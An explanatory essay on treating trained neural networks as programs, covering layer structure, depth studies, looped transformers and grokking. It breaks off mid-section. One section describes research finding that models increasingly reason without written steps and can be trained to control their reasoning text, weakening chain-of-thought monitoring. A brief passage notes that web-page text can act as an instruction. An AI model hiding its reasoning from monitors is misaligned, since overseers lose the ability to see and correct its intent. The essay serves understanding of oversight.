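# Trained neural networks as programs: what the comparison offers safety analysis and where it fails

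## What does it mean to call a trained network a program?

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. It takes an input in numerical form, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, multiplies and adds those numbers in a fixed order, and produces an output that stands for an answer, such as a label or the next word. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*, and a large language model has billions of them. An automatic procedure called *training* adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones, so no engineer chooses them individually.

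Since a computer runs this calculation, it is natural to call the network a program, and researchers have long done so. The description matters for safety because engineers already know how to make ordinary software more trustworthy by reading the code, testing it, proving things about it and patching its faults. How much of this applies to a trained network depends on what kind of program it is.

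### A network small enough to run by hand

A network consists of *layers*. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called a vector, and outputs another. One *unit*, or neuron, computes each number in the output. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers received, adds a constant called a *bias*, and usually applies a simple fixed function, the *activation function*. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero (ReLU(t) = max(t, 0)). Without a function like this between layers, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The numbers a network computes in turning a particular input into an output are its *activations*, which change with the input while the weights stay fixed.

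Two identities that appear in Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, are enough to build a network that returns the larger of two numbers. One is max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b): if a is larger, the gap between them tops b up to a, and if it is not, the ReLU gives zero and b remains. The other is b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), which carries b through a layer whose units can output only zero or positive numbers. Together they give

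max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

As code, this is four lines:

```
h1 = relu(a - b)
h2 = relu(b)
h3 = relu(-b)
out = h1 + h2 - h3
```

The first three lines form one layer and the last line forms another. The first layer's weights are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the second layer's are (1, 1, −1). With every bias set to zero, these nine weights specify the same computation as the four lines.

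| a, b | h1 | h2 | h3 | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7, 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| −4, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The unit h3 outputs zero on (3, 5) and (7, 2), so a tester who had only those two inputs could delete h3 and see no change in the network's output. On (−4, −1), the network without h3 would return 0, which is wrong.

Other weights compute the same maximum. Swap a and b throughout, and the network carries a through the layer and tops it up to b where needed. On (7, 2) its three units then hold 0, 7 and 0 instead of 5, 2 and 0, though the output is still 7. The two networks share an input-output function and differ in their *learned program*, the procedure that the weights carry out. (Nobody trained these two, but the distinction is the same for networks that came from training.)

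### How training finds weights

Training requires a number, called the *loss*, that measures how wrong the network is. The loss is usually an average over many examples. For a single example, *Neural Nets via Forward State Transformation and Backward Loss Transformation* (Jacobs and Sprunger, 2018) uses a common choice, half the squared difference between the output and the target.

Suppose the maximum network is correct except for the weight on h1 in the last line, which is 0.5 instead of 1. On (7, 2) the output is 0.5 × 5 + 2 = 4.5, the target is 7, and the loss is 3.125. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is the error times the activation, or −2.5 × 5 = −12.5. The slope is negative, so raising the weight lowers the loss, and *gradient descent* takes a small step in that direction. With a step size (the *learning rate*) of 0.01, the weight rises by 0.125 to 0.625, the output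 becomes 5.125, and the loss falls to about 1.76. On (3, 5), h1 is zero, so the slope would also be zero and the weight would not change.

Real training does this for all the weights at once and repeats it over a great many examples. It uses a method called backpropagation, which calculates every slope in one backward pass through the layers. This procedure sets the weights, but people still make many of the decisions. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the *architecture* fixes the number of neurons, their arrangement and the activation function, and that developers also choose settings such as the learning rate.

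### Attention and the residual stream

Large language models use an architecture called the *transformer*, and its layers connect differently from those of the maximum network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. From there, in the description by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, every layer takes its input from a running vector for each token and adds its result back to that vector. The running vector is the *residual stream*. At any depth it is just the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, it is 1,024 numbers long, according to Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*

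Two kinds of layer alternate. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately and has much the same shape as the maximum network, but is far wider. The *attention* layer moves information between tokens. It contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns proportions to the tokens so far, then adds a blend of their information in those proportions. While processing "it" in "the cat sat down because it", a head might take nine tenths of its blend from "cat". The head computes the proportions by comparing the tokens' vectors, so they change with the text, although the weights used in the comparison stay fixed. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

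### Where is the source code?

Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, gave the comparison with software its best-known form in *Software 2.0* (2017). Karpathy argued that an ordinary programmer specifies a program by writing each line, while the developer of a network collects examples of the desired behaviour, writes an architecture as a rough skeleton, and uses a search to find a program that works. In this comparison, the dataset and architecture are the source code, training is the compiler, and the finished network is the binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs and people rarely open. This fits how developers work. When a network fails on some rare case, they normally add labelled examples of that case and train again rather than correct the weights directly.

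*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out how a trained network does what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, compares it to reverse-engineering a binary program without its source code.

| Part of the network | Karpathy | Olah |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | source code | no counterpart |
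| Architecture | source code (the skeleton) | processor or virtual machine |
| Training | compiler | no counterpart |
| Weights | binary | binary |
| Activations | no counterpart | program state, memory |
| Neuron or feature direction | no counterpart | variable, memory location |

Karpathy and Olah both treat the weights as the binary, but they disagree about the source code. In Karpathy's version the developers already have it, while in Olah's nobody does, and the whole task is to recover something like it.

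The disagreement matters in practice because training is an unusual compiler. A correct compiler for an ordinary language preserves meaning, so the source code determines what the binary may do on every input. A dataset determines much less. Suppose the entire dataset for the maximum network is (3, 5) → 5 and (7, 2) → 7. The nine-weight network fits both pairs perfectly, and so does the version without h3, but their outputs differ whenever b is negative. A developer can therefore have and understand all of the source code in Karpathy's sense without knowing what the resulting binary does. Olah's version is more useful for anyone who wants to inspect a network before relying on it.

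The comparison also suggests why inspection might work. Nobody can understand a function by going through its possible inputs one at a time, since their number grows exponentially with the size of the input. Programmers who reverse-engineer a binary have the same problem, but they can study the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, but the reader has to find the variables. Olah points out that a statement such as y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x and y stand for. Similarly, `h1 + h2 - h3` makes sense only to someone who knows that h1 holds the amount by which a exceeds b. The network's nearest equivalent to a variable is a *feature*, a property of the input such as the presence of a car. The network represents a feature as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted combination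 of units. In the convenient case, a feature lines up with a single neuron, but Olah warned that many neurons have no single meaning.

In a June 2025 talk, summarised in *What's Software 3.0?* (2025), Karpathy counted plain-language prompts as a further kind of program and likened language models to operating systems. On that view, the weights are part of the machine that runs the prompt. They can still be a program themselves, just as an interpreter for a programming language is a program, but even a careful prompt gives an engineer little information about the learned program that runs it.

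### Three claims that share one phrase

"A trained network is a program" can mean that a computer can execute it, that training has found an algorithm within the architecture, or that a person can read that algorithm. People often confuse these claims, which require quite different evidence.

A computer can trivially execute a neural network, before training as well as after. Jacobs and Sprunger, who call neural networks "a special kind of computer program", run a two-layer example with starting weights such as 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25. The input (0.05, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.593, 0.597) and then (0.751, 0.773). Anyone can check each step with a calculator, but there is nothing to understand in the computation, because training has not yet shaped the weights for any purpose. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues formally that the full trace of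 a network's computation on an input is always available, and even amounts to a proof that this input gives this output, but is seldom a good explanation. A trace also covers only one input.

The claim that training finds an algorithm is substantive, because a network can run without containing one. A network's architecture is like a field-programmable gate array, a chip manufactured as a generic grid of logic components that an engineer later configures into a particular circuit, such as an adder. The network's weights correspond to the configuration. The chip runs under any configuration, so the fact that it runs is not evidence that it adds. If training finds an algorithm, the weights implement simple steps that build on one another and still work for inputs that were not in the training data. The alternative is closer to a lookup table, which stores separate answers. Researchers have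 found algorithms in some small networks, but how general this is remains an empirical question.

*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes a test, based on length, for what counts as a method. A program P admits an *f-succinct* algorithm if P implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where f sets how short the algorithm's description must be. Without such a limit, a network's complete list of matrices could count as an algorithm, and every network would have one. If f(n) = n, the limit rules out almost nothing. If f is the square root, a network with a billion-symbol description needs an algorithm that fits in about 32,000 symbols. A network that stores arbitrary answers will fail any demanding version of the test, because arbitrary answers have no short description.

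The test also shows why readability is a separate claim. A short algorithm may exist even if nobody has found it. No procedure can compute the length of an object's shortest description, called its Kolmogorov complexity, in general, so years of failed attempts to read a network would not prove that it contains no short algorithm. Even a short algorithm could use steps or variables for which people have no concept.

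Recent experiments show that a neural network can be readable when a language model writes its weights directly instead of training them. Karpathy said in 2017 that coding directly in weights was "kind of hard (I tried)". In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do it for small game-playing networks. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). For the game Breakout, Astra produced a network of 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero, in a single reply and without tools. Two language models then each translated the weights into Python without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. In both translations, two units track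 the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

So a network can contain a program that people can read. But Astra set the weights without any training, so the result is not evidence about what training finds. A trained network of the same kind uses nearly every weight, and the median weight size is 0.08, compared with 10 for the weights Astra set. Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra for a classifier of handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a neat set of rules. Astra's networks classified 49.6% of test images correctly on average, while training the same architecture gave 96.7%. The comparison is uneven because Astra had no access to the images. Still, people most want training for tasks where they have no program to write down.

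*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) compares weights constructed by a program with learned weights, using graded sets of problems about them. As difficulty rose, Astra's pass rate stayed at 100% for constructed weights but fell from 100% to 84% for learned weights, even where the answer did not depend on unseen data. That drop is fairly modest, and passing such a problem does not amount to giving a person a readable account. The paper also notes that constructed networks can be hard to read, even though the program inside them is known.

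### Alike to run, different to work on

In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, the computer scientist Tomas Petricek (2020) considers how the two kinds of program could differ if both are instructions that a machine follows one after another. He uses an idea from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations people perform with it. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are different concepts that happen to agree where both methods apply. Petricek applies the idea to programs by asking what people actually do with them.

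People execute conventional programs and trained networks in almost the same way, but they build them differently, writing logic for a program and adjusting numbers to fit sample data for a network. They try to understand a program by studying its code or asking whoever wrote it, and neither method works well on a deep network. They verify a program by proving that its code meets a specification of its key properties. Petricek observes that one can verify that a network multiplies and adds its weights correctly, but that proving anything about what it does with them is tricky. Debugging also differs, if Karpathy is right that developers repair a network by changing its data.

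Petricek accepts that size explains part of this. Nobody understands every line of an operating system either, and Petricek thinks large ordinary systems are already a different kind of program from small ones, because people need different operations to understand them. But Petricek also points to a difference that size doesn't explain, taken from *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* (Boge and Grünke, 2019), which compares physics simulations with machine learning. Anyone can in principle follow either kind of program step by step. However, someone knows or once knew why each line in a simulation is there, whereas explaining a single weight in a trained network would require going back through the entire learning process.

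Petricek asked whether any way of building, understanding or verifying programs could work the same for both kinds, and answered that this would certainly not happen soon. The Breakout experiments are a small exception for building and understanding, because the same language model can now write a strategy as Python or as weights, and translate the weights back. But in the tests by Goworek and colleagues, models could write a good strategy as code about a generation before they could write it as weights, and every model's code still scored higher than its networks.

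## Do layers run like a list of instructions?

In an ordinary program, most lines work only if the right lines have run before them. A network's layers also run in a fixed order. Researchers have deleted, swapped and repeated layers in working language models to test how much that order matters. The results are easiest to understand by looking at the arithmetic that joins one layer to the next.

### Adding instead of overwriting

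Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the usual arrangement, which looks like this in code, with h as the running vector:

```
a = attention(norm(h))
h = h + a
m = mlp(norm(h))
h = h + m
```

The function `norm` rescales the vector to a standard size before a layer reads it. Researchers who rearrange networks usually move an attention layer and the MLP after it together, and call the pair one layer. If f(h) stands for everything the pair adds, the update is

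h_next = h + f(h).

A programmer would write this as `h += f(h)`. Ordinary code relies more on assignments such as `tax = 0.2 * price`, which replace the variable's previous value.

The difference appears even in a toy example. Suppose a running vector has three positions, for a price, a tax and a total, and starts as (100, 0, 0). Layer A adds a fifth of the price to the tax position. Layer B adds the price and the tax to the total position. The equivalent code is `tax = 0.2 * price` followed by `total = price + tax`.

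| What runs | Total from the layers | Total from the code |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 120 | 120 |
| B only | 100 | error: tax has no value |
| B, then A | 100 | error: tax has no value |
| A, A, then B | 140 | 120 |

If A is removed, the code stops, but in the network layer B reads a zero in the tax position and returns an answer that is wrong but not absurd. Running A twice does no harm in the code, but in the network it adds the tax twice. A layer C that wrote a delivery date into a fourth position, which neither A nor B reads, could run at any point without changing the total.

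The same reasoning lets us predict what happens when layers in a real network are swapped, deleted or repeated. Two neighbouring layers normally produce h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h)). After a swap they produce h + f₂(h) + f₁(h + f₂(h)). Both sums contain a contribution from each layer, and they differ only to the extent that one layer's output changes what the other computes. Deleting f₁ removes its contribution and also changes the input to f₂. So if neighbouring layers are nearly independent, swapping them should do less damage than deleting one. Repeating a layer should add too much, unless the layer adds less when its contribution is already present. Whether layers are independent depends on the weights, not on the form of these equations, so it takes experiments to find out.

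### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran the deletion and swapping tests on four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. The models were small and already old, and the largest had 6.9 billion weights. The researchers deleted each layer in turn, then swapped each adjacent pair, and compared the altered model's next-token predictions with the original's on a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original accuracy. Models with more layers were less affected, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, as the equation predicts for nearly independent layers.

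The first and last layers behaved differently. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the model's predictions, spreading its probability over a great many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, so that without it the later layers receive vectors unlike any in training. Swapping the last two layers also ruined the Pythia models' predictions but left GPT-2's mostly unchanged. The researchers suspect that some of GPT-2's robustness comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. If so, the robustness is not due to the architecture alone.

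In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Qi Sun, Marc Pickett and colleagues compare the middle layers to a line of painters who pass a canvas along. Some are good at birds and others at wheels. If two of them change places, part of the background may end up on top of the foreground, but the painting isn't ruined. The painters could even all add their strokes at once. Sun and colleagues tested versions of this on Llama and BERT models by skipping, reordering and looping layers, and by running them in parallel.

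Csordás and colleagues reviewed this work and found that models tolerate such changes on most tasks but not on mathematical ones, such as the school word problems in the GSM8K test. In one study they cite, Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed half of a network's layers, which had little effect on its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but made it worse at mathematics. This makes sense because each step of a multi-step calculation needs the result of the one before. An average over ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to what a deletion has broken, since a model could keep 95% of its accuracy and still lose most of its arithmetic.

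Swapping neighbouring layers also leaves distant layers in their original order, so it can easily miss dependence between them. Csordás and colleagues looked for dependence at any distance by removing one layer's contribution from the input to a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. Most pairs of layers barely interacted, but a few interacted strongly, including some that were far apart. The researchers compare these pairs to *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a repeated phrase. An earlier layer records, for each token, which token came before it. A later head uses those records to find the last time the current token appeared and copies what followed. These two steps must run in order, as they would in code. Removing a whole layer's contribution is also a coarse test, because a layer writes many features at once and only some of them may matter to a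 later layer.

### What the later layers do

Csordás and colleagues then asked whether later layers build on earlier ones. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems, and also used Qwen 3 models. They skipped a layer, let the effect pass through the rest of the network, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. They kept the largest change across all tokens and problems, so that a layer that matters only occasionally would still count.

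Skipping a layer in roughly the first half of the network often changed what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. The later layers still mattered just as much for predicting the next token. But skipping second-half layers only on earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the current prediction. Results from a technique called the *logit lens* support this. It applies the network's final output weights to the running vector partway through, to show which next token the network would predict if it stopped there. From about the middle of the network, these early predictions quickly came to resemble the final one. So the first half somewhat resembles a program running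 step by step, but the second half looks more like a long series of small corrections.

If layers worked like instructions, problems with more steps should use more layers. The researchers tested this with mathematics problems graded by difficulty and questions that require a known number of linked facts, using 20 examples at each level. Harder problems did not use later layers more. They also fitted linear maps between two separately trained Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 14 billion weights, to predict the larger model's running vector from the smaller model's. The best matches came at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The larger model seems to spread the same kind of computation over more and smaller steps, whereas programmers usually add lines to make a program do something new.

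How closely a transformer's layers resemble a list of instructions depends partly on its training data and architecture. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models of 244 million weights from scratch on mathematics problems, the models used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, an architecture that reuses the same layers.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the work to a wider range of model sizes and task difficulties. *Effective depth* is the point at which a network moves from composing features to refining its answer. One measure is the angle between what a layer adds and the vector it adds to. The layer erases existing content when the two point in opposite directions and strengthens it when they point the same way. By this measure, the effective depth is the layer where the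 average switches from erasing to strengthening. The table gives it as a percentage of all layers for Qwen 2.5 base models and for versions that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained to write long chains of reasoning.

| Model size | Layers | Everyday text: base / long reasoning | School maths: base / long reasoning | Competition maths: base / long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 61 / 64 | 61 / 61 | 61 / 64 |
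| 7 billion | 28 | 61 / 61 | 43 / 61 | 61 / 61 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 58 / 56 | 65 / 65 | 65 / 65 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 69 / 67 | 73 / 67 | 73 / 73 |

Hu and colleagues read these numbers as stable. The long-reasoning models solve harder problems without using a larger share of their layers, which suggests that their gains come from writing more text. But the table shows effective depth rising slightly with model size, and the measures give different levels. Another measure, based on how soon the five most likely next tokens begin to match the final five, puts effective depth at 86 to 97%. A third gives 7% for one small model on school maths and 82% for two others of the same size. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The broad pattern is more convincing than any particular percentage, and the term "effective depth" can mislead, because the "ineffective" layers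 still shape the next token.

### Layers that run more than once

Programs often repeat the same instructions in a loop. A standard transformer has no loops, but developers can add one by running a block of layers several times with the same weights. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared such *looped* networks with standard ones at two sizes, based on designs with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. They also trained *depth-grown* networks, which start with few layers and gain more during training by copying the ones in the middle. The copies can then diverge as training continues.

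Some of their tests were simple tasks that they call reasoning primitives, such as copying words or tracing a variable through a series of assignments (a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b, c=?). Others asked for facts without giving any text to find them in. These are average scores out of 100 for the larger design:

| Network | Distinct layers | Layers run | Factual questions | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
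| 4 layers, run once | 4 | 4 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 4 | 24 | 15.1 | 33.8 |
| 12 layers, run once | 12 | 12 | 17.3 | 35.4 |
| 12 layers, middle 4 run four times | 12 | 24 | 17.0 | 39.9 |
| 24 layers, run once | 24 | 24 | 18.6 | 34.6 |
| 24 layers, depth-grown | 24 | 24 | 19.1 | 48.0 |

Running the same four layers six times doubled the score on reasoning primitives and almost matched a network with six times as many distinct layers. It helped less with facts, because storing more facts requires more weights. On short mathematical word problems, however, the network with the looped middle scored 6.9, against 13.6 for the standard 24-layer network.

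Layer order clearly matters in one of these networks, the fully looped one. Swapping a single layer in its middle damaged it far more than the same swap damaged the standard or depth-grown network. Giving the looped network separate layers at its start and end, as in the fourth row, made it robust again. So two networks of the same depth, trained on the same text, can differ sharply in how much they resemble an ordered list of instructions.

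Kapl and colleagues also repeated middle blocks in networks that had never looped in training. In the depth-grown networks, this raised accuracy on a word-copying task to as much as twice its original level. Most of the gain came from one repetition, two usually gave the best result, and further repetitions often lowered accuracy. The standard network rarely benefited. A layer that adds a fixed amount each time would overshoot, like the tax in the toy example. The grown networks' middle blocks must therefore do something that still makes sense when applied to its own output, which makes them much more like the body of a loop.

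### A fixed number of steps

An ordinary program can loop until it has finished, while even a looped network usually runs a preset number of layers for each token. For example, a prompt might set x1 = 7, x2 = x1, x3 = x2 and so on, and end with a question about the last variable's value. A short program could follow a chain of any length, but a network can take only as many consecutive steps as the number of layers it runs.

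The model could follow more than one link per layer. Attention works on all tokens in parallel, so one layer could connect every variable to its source's source, and the next could jump twice as far. Ten rounds of this could cover 1,024 links. But whatever the weights, some chains will be too long for the model to follow.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC0, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes, and which may grow wider with the input but not deeper. Such circuits can multiply or sort numbers, but they probably can't evaluate logical formulas with unlimited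 nesting or track five objects through an unlimited series of shuffles. Those tasks lie outside TC0 if, as complexity theorists generally expect, TC0 is smaller than a class called NC1.

The theorem describes a limit that appears as inputs grow, so a particular network could still solve every case up to some length. It does not establish whether training will find the solutions that a network can represent. The limit holds for every possible setting of the weights, so more training cannot remove it. RASP, a programming language with operations modelled on transformer layers, has the same limit because its programs cannot loop for as long as the input requires.

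A language model can get around the limit by writing out its working. In a single pass, information only moves up the stack. When a layer attends to earlier tokens, it reads their vectors at that same depth, never the results from higher layers. But a written token comes from the top of the stack and re-enters at the bottom as part of the input. A network with 80 layers that writes 100 tokens of working can therefore carry out up to 8,000 layer steps in sequence before it begins its answer. In the chain above, it could write down each variable's value and use it to find the next.

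This intermediate text is called a *chain of thought*. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Csordás and colleagues point out that when a network writes out its intermediate steps, most of the detail in its running vector doesn't pass through the text directly, because the vector holds thousands of numbers and a written token is one choice from a list. However, choosing a definite symbol also clears away small errors before the next step. Another weakness is that people rarely write out every arithmetic operation, so a network trained on their text may not write enough steps where it needs them.

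### The prompt as part of the program

The prompt "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b, c=?" is a small program. Like an interpreter, a network that answers it correctly reads instructions as data and carries them out. The Python interpreter's own code stays the same from one script to the next, but what the computer does depends on the script. Similarly, a network with the same weights will translate a paragraph or count its words, depending on the prompt.

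In small networks the interpreter is unreliable. A correct interpreter would not need practice on a particular kind of script, but when Kapl and colleagues tested variable tracing in code with one or two links, most of their models did little better than chance without further training. After 64 training examples, the depth-grown network and the one with a looped middle had risen above chance, while the standard network was still close to chance after 128.

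Python's documentation defines what every valid script should do, but no document defines what a prompt means to a set of weights. Python also keeps a script separate from the files it processes. A language model receives its instructions and documents as one stream of tokens, so a sentence on a web page can end up working as an instruction. Finally, a network's weights store far more knowledge of the world than an interpreter does, and nobody has listed what that knowledge includes.

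Inspecting a network's weights can't by itself predict everything the network will do, just as understanding an interpreter doesn't tell you what every script will do. Someone who understood all of Python's source code would know which operations a script can perform and how each one works, but not whether tomorrow's script deletes a file. Similarly, studying weights might reveal that a network contains an induction head, or that it tends to refuse certain requests. To predict a behaviour that depends on the prompt, an inspector also needs the prompt, or an argument that covers every prompt. If the network writes out its reasoning, the program is not complete when the run starts, because each new sentence becomes part of the input for the next. The evidence about that run therefore includes the text the network wrote during it.

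### Visible reasoning as an execution log

Engineers often make software write an execution log, a record of each step that helps them find out what went wrong. A chain of thought looks like such a log, and developers use it as one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is typical to have one AI system monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them.

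The limit on serial steps is a reason to expect a model's reasoning text to be an informative log of its computation. If a task needs more steps than the layers can perform in one pass, some intermediate results have to go through the text, where a monitor may see them. Steps that fit within a single pass need not appear there. The programmer of an ordinary program writes the line that prints a variable's value, and so knows that the log matches the variable, whereas reasoning text is a product of training and nothing forces it to describe the underlying computation.

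Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, judged that reading a model's chain of thought was a promising way to catch intent to misbehave, though it would miss some cases. They warned that this ability to monitor models might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

Evidence that supported their worry came in December 2026, when the institute's researchers published results from testing frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra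 solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but the gap is large.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues, had reported that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower *perplexity*. Perplexity is the usual training loss for text, expressed differently. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without written steps. The researchers then measured how well models can control what their reasoning text contains. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control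 their chains of thought, and that’s good* had reported that models had little such control. The November study found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase it, and so can training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call reasoning without written steps and control over reasoning text imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model. Even so, they expect monitoring through the chain of thought to become harder as models improve.

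The link with perplexity is awkward for safety because language models are ordinarily trained to lower perplexity, so the problem can arise without any developer trying to hide anything. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of this link and asks all frontier laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

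It is less clear whether looped layers are partly responsible. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping, and the fear that this would make its reasoning opaque. The fear is reasonable because loops add serial steps that produce no text. But according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth of computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), translated in the same article, argues that stronger models write less mainly because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less.

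An experiment on Ouro, a family of openly available looped models, offers some support for separating the two issues. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that on most of its eight tasks, the models wrote about as much text regardless of how many times their layers looped. Changes in the text's length also did not correlate significantly with changes in how informative it was, so a shorter chain of thought is not by itself a sign of a less useful one.

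If Pachocki's figure is right, extra depth probably explains only part of Astra's improvement, and the network must be getting more done in each pass. In the experiments on effective depth, the later layers of open models from 2024 and 2025 mostly refined the prediction of the next token, so a better-trained network could have gained a good deal by using those layers to combine intermediate results instead. Measuring effective depth in the newest models would test this idea, but outside researchers don't have access to the activations they would need from closed models such as Astra.

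## Does training converge on a program?

A network can reach a low loss by storing the answers to its training examples or by computing them with a method that also works on new examples. In one small task, modular addition, researchers have watched a network start with stored answers and end with a method. Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing an ordinary sum by a fixed number. Modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 gives 2.

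A network could do modular addition by learning the short rule or by memorising the finite table of answers. To find out which it has done, researchers train it on part of the table and test it on the rest.

### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on tables for addition, division and other operations. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks weren't told which numbers were larger or adjacent. In the best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It was almost perfect on its training pairs in under 1,000 steps. On the other pairs it made hardly any progress until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late improvement *grokking*.

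Stored answers can't supply the missing entries, so something else must have developed in the weights. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, identified it for addition modulo 113 by training a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and reverse-engineering it.

### Addition by rotation

The network's embedding places every number on a circle. It represents a by the coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where p is the modulus and k, the *frequency*, is how many times the numbers go round the circle before they return to 0. Adding b means turning further round, and because a circle closes on itself, the answer wraps around at the right place. The attention layer and the MLP compute the new position by multiplying coordinates, using school identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The output weights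 then give each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, the right answer c = 2 scores cos(2π × 5/5) = 1, while c = 1 scores cos(2π × 6/5), or about 0.31. The table adds a second frequency.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
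| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

With both frequencies, the right answer's lead grows from 0.69 to 2.5. Combining frequencies matters more on larger circles. Modulo 113 with k = 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

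The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Of the 512 units in the MLP, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. When the researchers removed all terms from the output scores except those at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the removed terms had been slightly harmful noise. When they instead blocked the ten directions that carry those frequencies (a cosine and a sine for each) from the MLP to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

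### What happened before the jump

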